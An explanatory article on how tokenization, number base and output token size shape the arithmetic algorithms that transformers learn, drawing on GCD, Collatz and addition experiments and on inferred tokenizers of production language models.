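# How input encoding and tokenization shape which algorithm a transformer learns

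## Tokens, embeddings, positions and what counts as a learned algorithm

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It works on sequences of tokens, the smallest units it can read or write, which come from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Numbers, graphs, permutations and words must all be turned into such sequences before a transformer can process them, usually in one of several possible ways. For example, the number 347 can be written as one token or as three, with either the hundreds digit or the units digit first, and it can also be written in base two instead of base ten. An encoding is the whole scheme for writing an object as tokens: the units, their order, the number base and the signals that mark position. Models trained on different encodings of the same problems often differ in accuracy, in the mistakes they make and in how well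 they handle longer inputs. It is harder to determine whether they also carry out different procedures.

### From characters to an answer

In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026), Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann trained very small decoder-only transformers on three-digit additions such as 347 + 231 = 578. A decoder-only transformer predicts text one token at a time from the tokens before it. The models had four layers, about 3.4 million parameters and a vocabulary of 1,003 tokens: the integers from 0 to 999, a plus sign, an equals sign and a filler.

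A tokenizer, which is a program separate from the network, first cuts the text. With digit tokens the sum becomes eleven tokens, and with whole-number tokens it becomes five:

| Encoding | Input tokens | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Digit tokens | 3, 4, 7, +, 2, 3, 1, = | 5, 7, 8 |
| Whole-number tokens | 347, +, 231, = | 578 |

The network then replaces each token with its embedding, a list of numbers (256 of them in these models) from a table with one row per token. A token gets the same row wherever it appears, so the 3 in 347 and the 3 in 231 start out as identical vectors, although one stands for three hundred and the other for thirty. The rows begin as random numbers, so before training nothing in them relates 347 to 348.

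What separates the two 3s is the position label, a signal that marks where in the sequence a token stands. Some models add a second vector to the embedding, one for each position. Others rotate vectors inside the attention step by an angle that grows with position, so that the comparison between two tokens depends on the distance between them. Without any label, the "=" position would receive the same result from the first attention layer for 347 + 231 as for 743 + 132, or for any other shuffle of those tokens. (Later layers could recover some of the order, because each position has access only to what precedes it.)

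In an attention layer, each position collects information from itself and earlier positions. Position *i* computes a query vector *q<sub>i</sub>*, and every available position *j* computes a key *k<sub>j</sub>* and a value *v<sub>j</sub>*. Position *i* receives a weighted average of the values, with weights proportional to exp(*q<sub>i</sub>* · *k<sub>j</sub>* / √*d*), where *d* is the dimension of the key vectors. To gather the digits in one column of the sum, a model has to learn queries and keys that put high weight on the 7 and the 1 and little on the rest. A feed-forward layer then transforms the vector at each position separately, and can compute something like 7 + 1 = 8. Both kinds of layer add their results to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream.

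After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position (here "=") to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, then normalises the scores into probabilities. Each forward pass produces one token, which is the complete answer when whole numbers are tokens. With digit tokens, the first pass produces only the 5, which is added to the end of the sequence before the model runs again for the 7, and then again for the 8.

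Training adjusts all the parameters to lower the next-token loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. For digit tokens the loss on the answer has three terms:

−log *p*(5) − log *p*(7 | 5) − log *p*(8 | 5, 7)

The loss has one term, −log *p*(578), if 578 is a single token, and three terms if each digit is a token. A model that guesses uniformly among valid answers has the same total loss either way, since 3 × ln 10 = ln 1000 ≈ 6.9. Baeumel and colleagues point out that tokenization changes how this difficulty is spread over the predictions, as either three ten-way choices or a single thousand-way choice.

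### Which models use which tokens

Most production tokenizers work in two steps, formalized in *TokTier* (2026). A pattern first splits the text into pieces, and then byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds its vocabulary by merging frequent neighbouring units into longer ones, encodes each piece separately. The pattern determines how many digits a piece can contain. OpenAI's older R50K pattern allows any number of consecutive digits, while the later CL100K pattern allows at most three (*Online Tokenization with Optimal Delay in Linear Time*, 2026). Without a limit, frequency determined which numbers got their own tokens. In GPT-2 and GPT-3, these included small numbers, recent years and round values such as 10000, while other numbers were split arbitrarily (Buckley, 2024).

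Most developers have since settled on either one token per digit or groups of up to three. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) gives consistency as its reason for single digits. Groups of three make sequences shorter but require many more number tokens in the vocabulary. The groups also depend on which end of the number the tokenizer starts from. OpenAI's o200k_base scans from the left and takes up to three digits at a time, so it splits 1234567890 into 123, 456, 789 and 0 (*BrahmicTokenizer-131K*, 2026). The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes cutting from the right, so that groups line up with thousands and millions. Arcee's first pattern for this took minutes on single documents that contained very long digit strings, so the company replaced it with a staged rule that gives the same cuts. If a vocabulary contains all the necessary groups, it can represent a number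 with either segmentation. The segmentation that the tokenizer produces by default is called the canonical tokenization.

Anthropic does not publish Claude's tokenizer, so outsiders have had to infer it. Buckley asked Claude 3 to copy "1000" under a cap on output tokens. It returned "1" with a cap of two tokens and "1000" with a cap of three, which suggests an unseen opening token followed by "1" and "000", with digits grouped from the right. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, used Anthropic's token counter on the first *k* digits of long numbers. The count rose at *k* = 1, 4, 7 and so on up to 40, which shows that digits are grouped in threes. Desyatirikov concludes that the groups start from the left, but the counts cannot establish the direction, because *k* digits make ⌈*k*/3⌉ groups from either end. Desyatirikov partly acknowledges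 this by allowing that the segmentation might change as the string grows, as it would if grouping started from the right.

For open models, the tokenizer files show exactly how numbers are split into tokens. Baeumel and colleagues inspected the vocabularies of some twenty model families, and Docs.rs' *llm-tokenizer 1.4.0* reproduces the pattern for the Kimi models of the Chinese company Moonshot. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) covers Olmo 3, an open model that uses mainly three-digit groups. DeepSeek's V3 and V4 have byte-identical patterns and merge tables, according to *TokTier*. Since DeepSeek-R1 builds on V3, the multi-digit tokens that Baeumel and colleagues found in R1 are also in V4.

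| 1234567 becomes | Model families | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Llama 1 and 2, Mistral, Gemma 1 to 3, Qwen up to Qwen3, Phi-3, Solar Open | Baeumel and colleagues; *TokTier*; *Solar Open Technical Report* |
| 123, 456, 7 | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Kimi K2 to K2.6 | Buckley; Docs.rs |
| 1, 234, 567 | Claude 3 (inferred), Arcee Trinity Large | Buckley; *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* |
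| Tokens of several digits | DeepSeek V3 and V4, Olmo 3, Phi-4, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5.1 (inferred) | *TokTier*; *Language Models Compare Quantities*; Baeumel and colleagues; Desyatirikov |

A family name is a poor guide, since Llama, Phi and DeepSeek all switched from single digits to larger tokens between versions.

### Why equal information is not enough

A fixed rule can convert 3, 4, 7 into 347 and back without losing information, so with unlimited computation and data, the choice between them would hardly matter. But a transformer has a fixed number of layers for each output token and a finite set of examples, and it has to use some of both on any conversion that the encoding leaves undone. The choice of encoding also matters for ordinary text. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut, 2026) compared models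 that differed only in which of 54 tokenizers they used. In each of 31 languages, prediction quality varied more across tokenizers than across random restarts of training. Part of that variation may come from how much text each model saw, because the number of training steps was about constant and a tokenizer that compresses better fits more text into the same number of steps.

For numbers, one source of difference is what a single token gives away. The residue of a number mod *T* is the remainder after division by *T*, so 347 mod 10 is 7 and 347 mod 2 is 1. Residues add without help from the rest of the number:

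(*a* + *b*) mod *T* = ((*a* mod *T*) + (*b* mod *T*)) mod *T*

The units digit of 347 + 231 depends only on the 7 and the 1. With digit tokens, each number's residue mod 10 is itself a token. With whole-number tokens, the model has to learn to encode that residue in each of a thousand embedding rows. Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu (2026), in *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*, ask how often a token for 153 would have to occur before a model could learn how it differs from 154. Digit tokens also allow column addition, which has only 200 cases to learn (ten digits by ten digits, with or without a carry), whereas 500,500 ordered pairs of whole numbers have a sum below 1,000.

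Tokenization also changes the distance between the tokens a model must combine. In the digit version, the 7 and the 1 of the units column are four positions apart, and in general the matching digits of two *n*-digit numbers are *n* + 1 apart. A learned rule of looking four positions back therefore works for three-digit numbers but not for ten-digit numbers. In the whole-number version, the two number tokens are always two positions apart. Tokenization can also shift the positions of later text. According to the counts in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026), going from 99 to 100 adds a token in Gemma and Qwen, which moves the rest of the sentence by one position, but adds none in Llama 3.

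Finally, encodings differ in what each output token must contain. In 347 + 285 = 632, the leading 6 is 3 + 2 plus a carry from the tens column, which itself receives a carry from the units. A model that writes digits from left to right must compute the carry from the tens before it writes anything, but it can leave the final 2 for later. A model with whole-number tokens must compute all three digits in one pass. In the experiments of Baeumel and colleagues, performance depended mainly on the output encoding and little on the input encoding.

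### What counts as a learned algorithm

The task is the mapping from questions to answers. The learned algorithm, or mechanism, is the procedure a trained model uses to produce those answers. Different algorithms can earn a perfect score, so the score alone doesn't show which one a model uses. A model that always answers 578 here might add column by column with carries, recall a stored answer, or combine a rough estimate of the sum (between 575 and 584) with its exact last digit (8). Researchers use four kinds of evidence to distinguish these candidates.

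Systematic errors can be studied without access to the model's internals. On 347 + 285, column addition that drops its carries gives 522, while a poor size estimate combined with the correct residue mod 10 could give 622 or 642. Such errors can rule out procedures that would not produce them, but different procedures may produce the same errors, and this method cannot be used on a model that makes none. One well-studied case is the errors caused by splitting long numbers into groups of three digits.

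A linear probe is a simple classifier, trained on a model's internal activations, that tests whether some quantity can be read from them. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, trained probes to recover residues from a 300-million-parameter transformer's embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, the probes scored 96 for parity and 85 for the last digit. Embeddings therefore acquire information about numbers from training on ordinary text, though they start with none. Number embeddings often show Fourier features, components that rise and fall like sines and cosines with fixed periods such as 2, 5 and 10, but these features don't prove that a model has the residues. An LSTM, an older kind of network, showed a stronger period-10 component than the transformer after training on the same data, yet probes on it stayed at chance. Fu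 and colleagues prove that such a component is necessary but not sufficient for a linear probe to work.

A successful probe shows that information is available in a given form, but not that the model uses it. If a probe fails, the information may still be present. Some of Baeumel and colleagues' whole-number models added fairly well, even though a probe for digits arranged on a circle could not recover the answer from them.

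Causal interventions test whether a model uses the information in its activations. If one component of the activation at "=" carries the answer's units digit in a whole-number model, then copying that component from the run on 124 + 365 = 489 into the run on 347 + 231 should change the answer from 578 to 579. Success shows that the component affects the output as predicted on the inputs tested, but not how the rest of the procedure works. The edit can also push the network into states it never reaches by itself.

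The remaining evidence is how the model behaves on inputs outside the training range. The most important test is length generalization, which means answering correctly on inputs longer than any in training. Procedures that give the same answers on three-digit numbers can give different answers on ten-digit numbers, so success on the longer inputs is strong evidence that the model isn't just recalling stored answers. Failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have learned a sound procedure but not been trained on the position labels that longer inputs use. The test can't be run when each whole number up to 999 is a single token, because 1,000 has no token.

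### Three things an encoding can change

An encoding can change which algorithm a model learns. For example, one model may add by columns and another by size and residue, and the two then differ in their errors, probe results and responses to intervention. An encoding can also make the same algorithm easier or harder to learn, so that two models reach the same mechanism after different amounts of training. Or it can change what each forward pass has to produce, so that the two models are learning different tasks.

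Accuracy alone does not show whether a change of encoding altered the task, the learned algorithm or how readily training finds it. An accuracy gap that closes with more training suggests a difference in learning speed, but a gap that persists may mean either that the models learned different algorithms or that a training run got stuck. A change of task is the easiest to check, because it follows from the encoding. It can be found without an experiment by comparing what each model must output at each step and what input is available at that step. If two models write the answer digit by digit in the same order and only the encoding of the operands differs, each step has the same target. Any accuracy gap must then come from the algorithm or from how readily training finds it.

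## How the number base decides which arithmetic a model learns

The last digit of a number in base *B* is its remainder after division by *B*. In base 10, the final 0 of 120 shows that the number is a multiple of 2 and of 5, but divisibility by 3 depends on all three digits. In base 6, the same number is written 320. Its final 0 shows that it is a multiple of 2 and of 3, but divisibility by 5 now depends on all three digits. Changing the base therefore changes which remainders a model can compute from a single token.

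Two series of experiments tested how much the base matters by training small transformers on one problem in many bases. The problem, the architecture and the distribution of examples stayed the same, but the comparison is imperfect because a larger base also shortens the sequences, adds digit tokens and changes how the answer is written.

### Greatest common divisors

The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two integers is the largest integer that divides both. *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor* (Charton, 2023) trained encoder-decoder transformers, which read the input with one stack of layers and write the answer with another, to compute the GCD. The standard model had four layers and about 34 million parameters. Charton sampled the training pairs uniformly from the integers between 1 and a million and encoded each integer as a plus sign followed by one token per digit.

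Most random pairs of integers have a small GCD. The chance that it equals *k* is 6/(π²*k*²), so a model that always answers 1 is right 61% of the time. Charton therefore also used a second test set, in which the GCDs from 1 to 100 were about equally common, and counted how many of them each model got right.

| Base | Primes that divide it | GCDs correct, out of 100 | Accuracy on random pairs | Accuracy implied by the rules below |
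|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 7 | 81.6% | 81.1% |
| 10 | 2, 5 | 13 | 84.7% | 84.4% |
| 11 | 11 | 2 | 61.8% | 61.3% |
| 15 | 3, 5 | 9 | 71.7% | 71.2% |
| 30 | 2, 3, 5 | 27 | 94.7% | 95.0% |
| 420 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 38 | 96.8% | 97.0% |
| 1000 | 2, 5 | 14 | 84.7% | 84.4% |

The size of the base matters much less than its prime factors. Bases 10, 100 and 1000 all scored 84.7%, although a number takes three times as many tokens in base 10 as in base 1000. Bases 10 and 11 produce sequences of nearly the same length, but their scores differ by 23 points.

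Charton found three rules that predict practically every answer, right or wrong:

1. A model gives the same answer to almost all pairs with the same GCD.
2. The GCDs it gets right are products of primes that divide the base, each up to some power.
3. For any other GCD, it answers with the largest number it has learned that divides the true one.

In base 10, the learned numbers are the products of 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 with 1, 5 or 25. Thirteen of these are no larger than 100. If the true GCD is 15, the model answers 5, and if it is 7, the model answers 1.

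The rules also determine the accuracy. The probabilities of all the GCDs that a model can get right add up to 6/π² times a factor of *p*²/(*p*² − 1) for each prime *p* that divides the base. For base 10 this is 0.608 × 4/3 × 25/24, or 84.4%. The product is within about half a percentage point of every measurement in the table. Charton's appendix combines the primes with a different, incorrect formula, which gives 88.6% for base 10 and 80.3% for base 15, so both models appear to fall short of their predicted accuracy.

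The rules amount to reading the last digits. For example, the GCD of 160 and 120 is 40. In base 2, the operands are 10100000 and 1111000, which end in five and three zeros. A binary number is a multiple of 2³ exactly when it ends in at least three zeros, so a model can detect that both are multiples of 8 by comparing the zeros. It has no such shortcut for the remaining factor of 5. The base-2 model answered 8 for 99.9% of test pairs whose GCD was 40.

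In base 10, a number is a multiple of 40 exactly when its last three digits form a multiple of 40 (000, 040, 080 and so on up to 960), because 40 divides 1000. Both 160 and 120 are multiples of 40. The next candidate, 80, divides 160 but not 120. The base-10 model output 40, again for 99.9% of such pairs.

Charton writes that models learned only the divisors they could test from the last two digits. This fits the results for large bases but not for small ones. Since 420² is a multiple of 16 but not of 32, the base-420 model should learn 16 but not 32, and it did. In the small bases, the base-10 model learned 16, which takes four digits to test, and the base-2 model learned 64, which takes six.

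A bigger network didn't help. In base 30, accuracy was 93.3% with fewer than 300,000 parameters and 93.4% with 714 million. In base 31, accuracy stayed at about 61% for models of every size.

All of this evidence comes from the models' answers, so it doesn't show how the layers process the digits. It does rule out Euclid's algorithm, the classical method of repeated division with remainder, because a model using that would not fail on every pair whose GCD is 3 and succeed on every pair whose GCD is 5.

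Accuracy can be a misleading measure of what a model has learned. In one variant, Charton trained base-10 models on pairs in which all GCDs from 1 to 100 were equally common. Accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% in a single epoch (300,000 examples). The models still sorted pairs into much the same classes, but the answer they gave for each class kept changing. Pairs with a GCD of 1, 3, 7 or 9 all got the answer 1 at epoch 266 and the answer 73 at epoch 268.

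### How training data can make up for the base

With longer training, some models also learned other primes. One base-1000 model correctly predicted 13 GCDs after 84 epochs, and then its loss stayed flat for about a hundred more. Between epochs 188 and 193, its accuracy on GCD 3 rose from 0.2% to 93%. By epoch 220 it correctly predicted 22 GCDs, the original 13 plus nine multiples of 3. Models in other large bases also learned small primes late, in roughly increasing order.

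Charton compares this to grokking, in which a model fits its training examples early but starts to get new ones right only much later. The resemblance is partial because these models got fresh examples throughout training and had no fixed set to memorise.

A plausible reason this happened mainly in large bases is that numbers have fewer digits in them. A number below a million has at most two digits in base 1000. Because 1000 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 3, the number is a multiple of 3 exactly when the sum of those digits is. The same test in base 10 involves up to six digits.

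Changing the training pairs had a much larger effect. Under uniform sampling, 90% of operands are above 100,000, so a model almost never sees a pair like (6, 9). Charton switched to log-uniform sampling, which makes one-digit operands as common as six-digit ones, and kept the uniform test set. Accuracy was then between 94% and 99% in every base. In base 11, accuracy rose from 61.8% to 97.4%, and the number of correctly predicted GCDs rose from 2 to 43. In base 10, that number rose from 13 to 48, and the model had learned GCD 3 by epoch 25.

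The models still learned the divisors of the base first and followed the three rules, but the list included more primes, up to 5 in base 2, 11 in base 10 and 23 in base 1024.

Repeating training examples can also help a model learn more GCDs, even if the operand distribution stays the same. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) used uniform operands in base 1000 and varied only how often each example recurred. They trained each model on about a billion examples, counting repeats. Models trained on almost every example just once learned 27 GCDs on average, while models trained on 25 million distinct examples, each repeated about 42 times, learned 62. With only a million distinct examples, models overfitted and stalled at 21.

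A transformer can learn divisibility by 3 from a decimal encoding. But the encoding makes divisibility by 2 and 5 so much easier to learn that a model trained on uniform, single-use data tends to get no further.

### The long Collatz step

In the second series the answer takes millions of different values, so a model can't succeed by sorting inputs into a few classes with one answer each. A Collatz sequence starts from any positive integer and repeats one rule: halve *n* if it is even, and replace it by (3*n* + 1)/2 if it is odd. A long Collatz step starts from an odd number, applies the odd rule until the result is even, and then halves until the result is odd again. From 7 it goes

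7 → 11 → 17 → 26 → 13

with *k* = 3 steps up and *k′* = 1 halving. In general, the result is

κ(*n*) = ((3/2)<sup>*k*</sup>(*n* + 1) − 1) / 2<sup>*k′*</sup>

which for 7 is (27/8 × 8 − 1)/2 = 13. A program for this function needs two loops, and their lengths depend on the input.

In *Transformers know more than they can tell*, Charton and Narayanan (2025) trained 56 models, one for each base from 2 to 57, on about 300 million odd numbers below 10¹². The models for bases 16, 24 and 32 reached 99.7% accuracy. Models for every even base except 38 reached at least 88%, while those for most odd bases stayed at 82% or less. Accuracy was 37% in base 11 and 25% in base 3.

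The odd bases clustered at a few levels, and the reason lies in the binary form of the input. The number of 1s at its end is *k*. Charton and Narayanan prove that the last *k* + *k′* + 1 binary digits determine both loop lengths, whatever the rest of the number is. Each pair (*k*, *k′*) therefore corresponds to one binary ending, and it covers a share of 1/2<sup>*k* + *k′*</sup> of all odd numbers. Models in all bases learned these classes in essentially the same order:

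| Binary ending | (*k*, *k′*) | Example | Total share of inputs so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | (1, 1) | 9 → 7 | 25% |
| 1011 | (2, 1) | 11 → 13 | 37.5% |
| 1101 | (1, 2) | 13 → 5 | 50% |
| 00111 | (3, 1) | 7 → 13 | 56.3% |
| 00101, 10011, 101111 | (1, 3), (2, 2), (4, 1) | 5 → 1, 19 → 11, 47 → 121 | 71.9% |

The base-3 model stopped after the first row and the base-11 model after the second. The models for bases 5, 13 and 19 stopped after the fourth, and those for bases 7 and 21 after the last. Accuracy was nearly always above 95% within a learned class and below 1% outside the learned classes. Two models with the same score also failed on mostly the same numbers. On 100,000 test inputs, the base-15 and base-17 models were both right on 80,997 and both wrong on 16,955, and they differed on about 2%.

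The wrong answers were also systematic. For example, the correct path from 13 is 13 → 20 → 10 → 5. The base-11 model had learned only *k′* = 1, so it would usually halve once and answer 10, twice the correct answer. In most odd bases, around 70% of all errors were exactly the right answer multiplied by a small power of two, such as 2, 4 or 8. When *k* was larger than any value a model had learned, the model mostly answered as if *k* were the largest value it knew and *k′* were 1. Charton and Narayanan conclude that in over 90% of failures the model did the arithmetic correctly for the wrong loop lengths.

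The base did affect the form of these errors. Correct answers are always odd, and in an even base a model can guarantee an odd answer by ending on an odd digit. The even-base models also did this when they had halved too few times, so their answers differed from an exact multiple of the correct answer by a small odd number. In base 26, the difference was usually 1, 13 or 169.

### Why odd bases fall behind

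Even bases have an advantage here. Each digit in base 32 contains five binary digits, and the last digit in base 24 gives a number's last three binary digits. In base 10, the last digit gives one, and each further digit gives one more. In an odd base, you need all of a number's digits just to tell whether it is even.

Charton and Narayanan considered whether models first translate their input into binary and then compute the step, which would mean extra work in an odd base. To test this, they trained separate models only to convert numbers from one base to another. Of 108 models, 8 reached 98% accuracy, all on easy conversions (base 4 to bases 2, 8 and 32, and base 12 to base 24). No model with an odd input base got above 0.2%. They take these results to refute the idea.

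Failing to write out all forty binary digits of a number near 10¹² makes a full conversion to binary very unlikely, but it doesn't show that a model can't work out the last four, which are all the base-11 Collatz model needs. The odd-base models clearly get this information somehow, but how they do it is still unknown.

Charton and Narayanan also trained models to output only *k* and *k′*, which should be easier than the full long step because it leaves out the arithmetic. Yet base 46 reached only about 56%, against 88 to 89% on the full long step. The odd-base models never got past 25%, since they always answered (1, 1). The researchers tentatively suggest that because (1, 1) gets at least one of the two numbers right in 75% of cases, training does little to move the models away from that answer. If that is right, the output a model is trained to produce can determine whether it learns to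 extract certain information from its input at all.

### Different rules or different progress

For the greatest common divisor (GCD) problem with uniform data, models in different bases learned different functions. Given a pair whose GCD is 30, the base-2 model answers 2, the base-10 model 10 and the base-30 model 30. For the long Collatz step, the models all learn in the same order, and the base mostly determines how far they get. One would expect both results if models first learn whatever is easy to extract and often useful. Each base makes it easy to test divisibility by different primes. In the Collatz problem, only the binary ending matters, and the shortest endings are the most common in every base.

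Changing the training data also affected the two problems differently. Charton and Narayanan made large values of *k* more common, much as log-uniform sampling had changed the divisor data. Accuracy fell below 1.5% in every odd base. They report that the change at best made no difference, but their figures show gains in several even bases, for example from 90.3% to 97.3% in base 54.

The contrast between the problems weakens, though, when the operands are log-uniform. The divisor models in all bases then went on to learn the small primes in roughly the same order, and they too began to differ mainly in how far they had got. The claim that the base selects the rule therefore applies only to what training finds first with a particular kind of data.

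In a simpler version of the Collatz problem, the base affects only how much data a model needs. Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026), in *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, trained models on a fixed set of integers to compute a single step, which is *n*/2 if *n* is even and 3*n* + 1 if *n* is odd. Models in all six bases got essentially every new number right once the training set was large enough. To reach 90% accuracy, they needed about 410 different integers in base 6 and about 6,200 in base 8.

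The difference comes from carries. Compare 3*n* + 1 for 169 and 173:

| | 169 | 3 × 169 + 1 | 173 | 3 × 173 + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 6 | 441 | 2204 | 445 | 2224 |
| Base 8 | 251 | 774 | 255 | 1010 |

The two inputs differ only in their last digit. This changes one digit of the result in base 6 and every digit in base 8. When 3 divides the base, the carry out of a digit depends only on that digit, so each output digit depends on at most two neighbouring input digits. In base 8, the carry out of a 2 or a 5 also depends on the carry into it, so changing the last digit can change every digit of the result.

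Gomezjurado Gonzalez predicted from this, before training, that base 6 would beat base 8 even though its sequences are longer. That prediction held, as did a second one, that bases divisible by 5 would become the easy ones if 5*n* + 1 replaced 3*n* + 1. After that change, base 10 needed fewer than 500 integers, while the number needed for base 6 rose to about 10,000. Which bases are easy therefore depends on the operation. The carry argument leaves some of the variation unexplained, since base 24 has the same advantage with carries as base 6 but needed about five times as many integers.

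### Bases 10, 100 and 1000 in language models

For language models, using single-digit tokens or groups of up to three digits is roughly like using base 10 or base 1000. Both bases have the prime factors 2 and 5, so the divisor results suggest that grouping should not change which remainders are easy to read from the last token, though it could still change how hard the arithmetic is to learn.

*Scaling Behavior for Large Language Models regarding Numeral Systems* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Pythia, a family of open language models, at five sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The models were trained on between 8,192 and 524,288 additions or multiplications of numbers with up to ten digits, in base 10, 100 or 1000, and had to answer without intermediate steps. When trained from random initial weights, models of every size needed less data in base 10 than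 in the other two bases.

When Zhou and colleagues instead fine-tuned the pretrained Pythia models, the three bases performed similarly on addition. Base 10 did at least as well as the larger bases, even though Pythia's tokenizer groups digits and pretraining had therefore given larger tokens an advantage. On multiplication, base 10 kept its lead even after fine-tuning, but exact answers were rare. One model with 1.4 billion parameters, trained from scratch on the largest set, got 90.9% of its sums of two ten-digit numbers right but only 1.8% of its products of two three-digit numbers. The multiplication comparison therefore depends on measures of how close the wrong answers were. Zhou and colleagues also did not tune every configuration fully, and some training runs seemed to collapse.

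Their explanation is that each token occurs more often in base 10. Base 1000 encodes the same digits in a third as many tokens and has a hundred times as many token types, so each type appears about 300 times less often on average. The number of column-addition cases grows even faster, from 200 in base 10 to two million in base 1000. The largest training set had about half a million sums with at most four columns each, so a base-1000 model could not have seen every case often enough to memorise it.

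Token size also affected the operand length at which the models failed. A fine-tuned base-1000 model got about 90% of sums right when one operand had eleven digits, one more than in training, because eleven digits still fit into four tokens. Its accuracy dropped to 0 once an operand needed a fifth token. For the fine-tuned base-10 model, the eleventh digit was already in a position it hadn't seen in training. When given 83186863480 + 3, it ignored the final 0 of the first number and answered 8318686351, the correct sum of 8318686348 and 3.

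Decimal notation also affects models that receive each number up to 999 as a single token rather than as separate digits. Fu and colleagues could read remainders mod 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from the number embeddings of Llama 3 8B, but did no better than chance for mod 7. In the much larger DeepSeek-V3, the probe for mod 7 scored 84 out of 100.

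## How much of the answer each output token must carry

A base-1000 model reads and writes three digits at a time. Experiments that change the base change the size of both input and output tokens, so they can't show whether large tokens are hard to read or hard to write. Baeumel and colleagues argue that the writing matters. They treat tokenization as a form of supervision, because the size of the output tokens determines how much of the answer a model has to get right in a single forward pass.

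### One large choice or three small ones

Writing 578 takes one choice among a thousand with whole-number tokens and three choices, each among ten, with digit tokens. A model that guesses uniformly has the same total loss either way, but a model that is partly right gets different feedback. Suppose the answer is 578 and the model puts nearly all its probability on 579. With a single output token, the loss depends only on the probability of 578, so it is as high as if the model had favoured 112. With digit tokens, the loss terms for the 5 and the 7 are close to zero and only the term for the 8 is large, so training mostly corrects the computation of that digit.

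The loss does not reflect that 578 is closer to 579 than to 112. A whole-number model can learn this, but only from the examples. If its vectors for 578 and 579 are similar, raising the score of one also raises the score of the other.

### Varying the input and the output separately

To find out whether input or output tokenization matters, Baeumel and colleagues added two mixed types of model to the pure ones. One type reads digit tokens and writes a whole-number token, so it receives 3, 4, 7, +, 2, 3, 1, = and must produce 578. The other reads 347, +, 231, = and writes 5, 7, 8. All four types had the same architecture and vocabulary and drew on the same training problems. For each type, the researchers tried 18 combinations of learning rate and weight decay with ten random seeds each, which made 720 models in total, and tested them on 500 held-out sums.

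The main experiment used numbers with their digits reversed, so 347 + 231 = 578 became 743 + 132 = 875. The first digit a model writes is then the units digit, which never depends on a carry.

The training curves fell into two groups according to the output. Models that wrote the answer digit by digit learned quickly and reliably, whichever tokens they read, while models that wrote it as a whole number were less reliable and less accurate. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that the output tokens cause the differences and that the input tokens hardly matter.

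The accuracies of their best checkpoints don't support the second half of that conclusion. The figures for the usual digit order are averages over the individual checkpoints they list.

| Input tokens | Output tokens | Accuracy, reversed order | Accuracy, usual order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Digits | 100% | 100% |
| Whole numbers | Digits | 98.6% | 100% |
| Digits | Whole numbers | 98.9% | 95.7% |
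| Whole numbers | Whole numbers | 85.3% | 89.9% |

In reversed order, the input and output formats matter about equally, and only models with whole numbers on both sides do badly. Changing the output from whole numbers to digits adds 13.3 points when the input is whole numbers and 1.1 points when it is digits. Making the same change to the input adds 13.6 points when the output is whole numbers and 1.4 points when it is digits. In the usual order, the output format matters more, but digit input still helps when the output is whole numbers.

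The curves and the table probably disagree because of the learning rate. The curves show all four types of model at 0.0001, while the five best models that read digits and wrote whole numbers all used 0.001. None of the settings tried worked comparably well for the models that read and wrote whole numbers.

These are averages over the four or five best checkpoints of each type, so they don't describe a typical run. For models with whole numbers on both sides, reversing the digits only renames the tokens, so both columns test the same problem. The 4.6-point difference between them must come from different seeds, settings and the choice of checkpoints, which makes it a rough measure of the noise. The benefit of digit input is larger than this difference in both columns, but only slightly in the second.

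The errors suggest that the input also affects the algorithm. In column addition, the units digit is the easiest because nothing carries into it. But models that read and wrote whole numbers got the hundreds digit right in 96.4% of sums, the tens digit in 92.2% and the units digit in only 85.7%. Since 85.3% of their answers were entirely correct, nearly every wrong answer had a wrong units digit. A procedure that estimates the size of the sum well but its residue mod 10 poorly would produce this pattern. When the input was split into digits, so that each operand's residue mod 10 had its own token, models that wrote whole numbers got the units digit right 99.8% of the time. Baeumel and colleagues did no causal interventions, so a difference in mechanism remains a plausible interpretation of the errors.

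### What a model has computed at the equals sign

Baeumel and colleagues also expected the output tokens to determine what a model computes at each step. Their "minimal computation hypothesis" is that a model computes what its next token requires and is under no direct pressure to compute more. They trained linear probes to recover each digit of the sum from the activations at "=", where the model produces its first output token.

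The results for reversed order matched the hypothesis. In models that write digits, the probes recovered the units digit, but accuracy for the other two stayed near the chance level of 10%. In models that write whole numbers, the probes could recover all three digits by the last layer, although the units digit was hard to read linearly when the input was also whole numbers.

The result for whole-number output was almost inevitable, because the model computes its token scores directly from the last activation at "=", which therefore has to determine the entire answer. The result for digit output is more informative. These models added almost perfectly, yet the probes could not decode the tens digit when the models wrote the units digit.

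In the usual order, a model has to compute whether the tens column produces a carry before it can write the hundreds digit. Although the loss at that position depends only on the hundreds digit, probe accuracy for the tens digit, which comes second in both orders, was higher in the usual order than in reversed order. It was 29% versus 11% in models that read digits, and 69% versus 12% in models that read whole numbers. For the third digit written (units in the usual order, hundreds in reversed order), it was 13% versus 10% and 56% versus 18%, respectively.

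The models behind these last figures all wrote digits and were all 100% accurate, so the large difference between them must come from the input. One possible explanation is that the hundreds digit depends only on whether there is a carry, not on the tens digit itself. A model that reads digits could compute just the carry, while a model that reads whole numbers may compute something closer to the full sum, from which the other digits can also be recovered.

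Nobody has run the two-by-two experiment on a production model, because these models use the same tokenizer for input and output. The closest evidence is an earlier study by the same group, which found separate pathways for the three digit positions in language models with multi-digit tokens, but only one pathway in models with single-digit tokens. That comparison can't separate the effect of input tokenization from that of output tokenization.

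### How often papers report number tokenization

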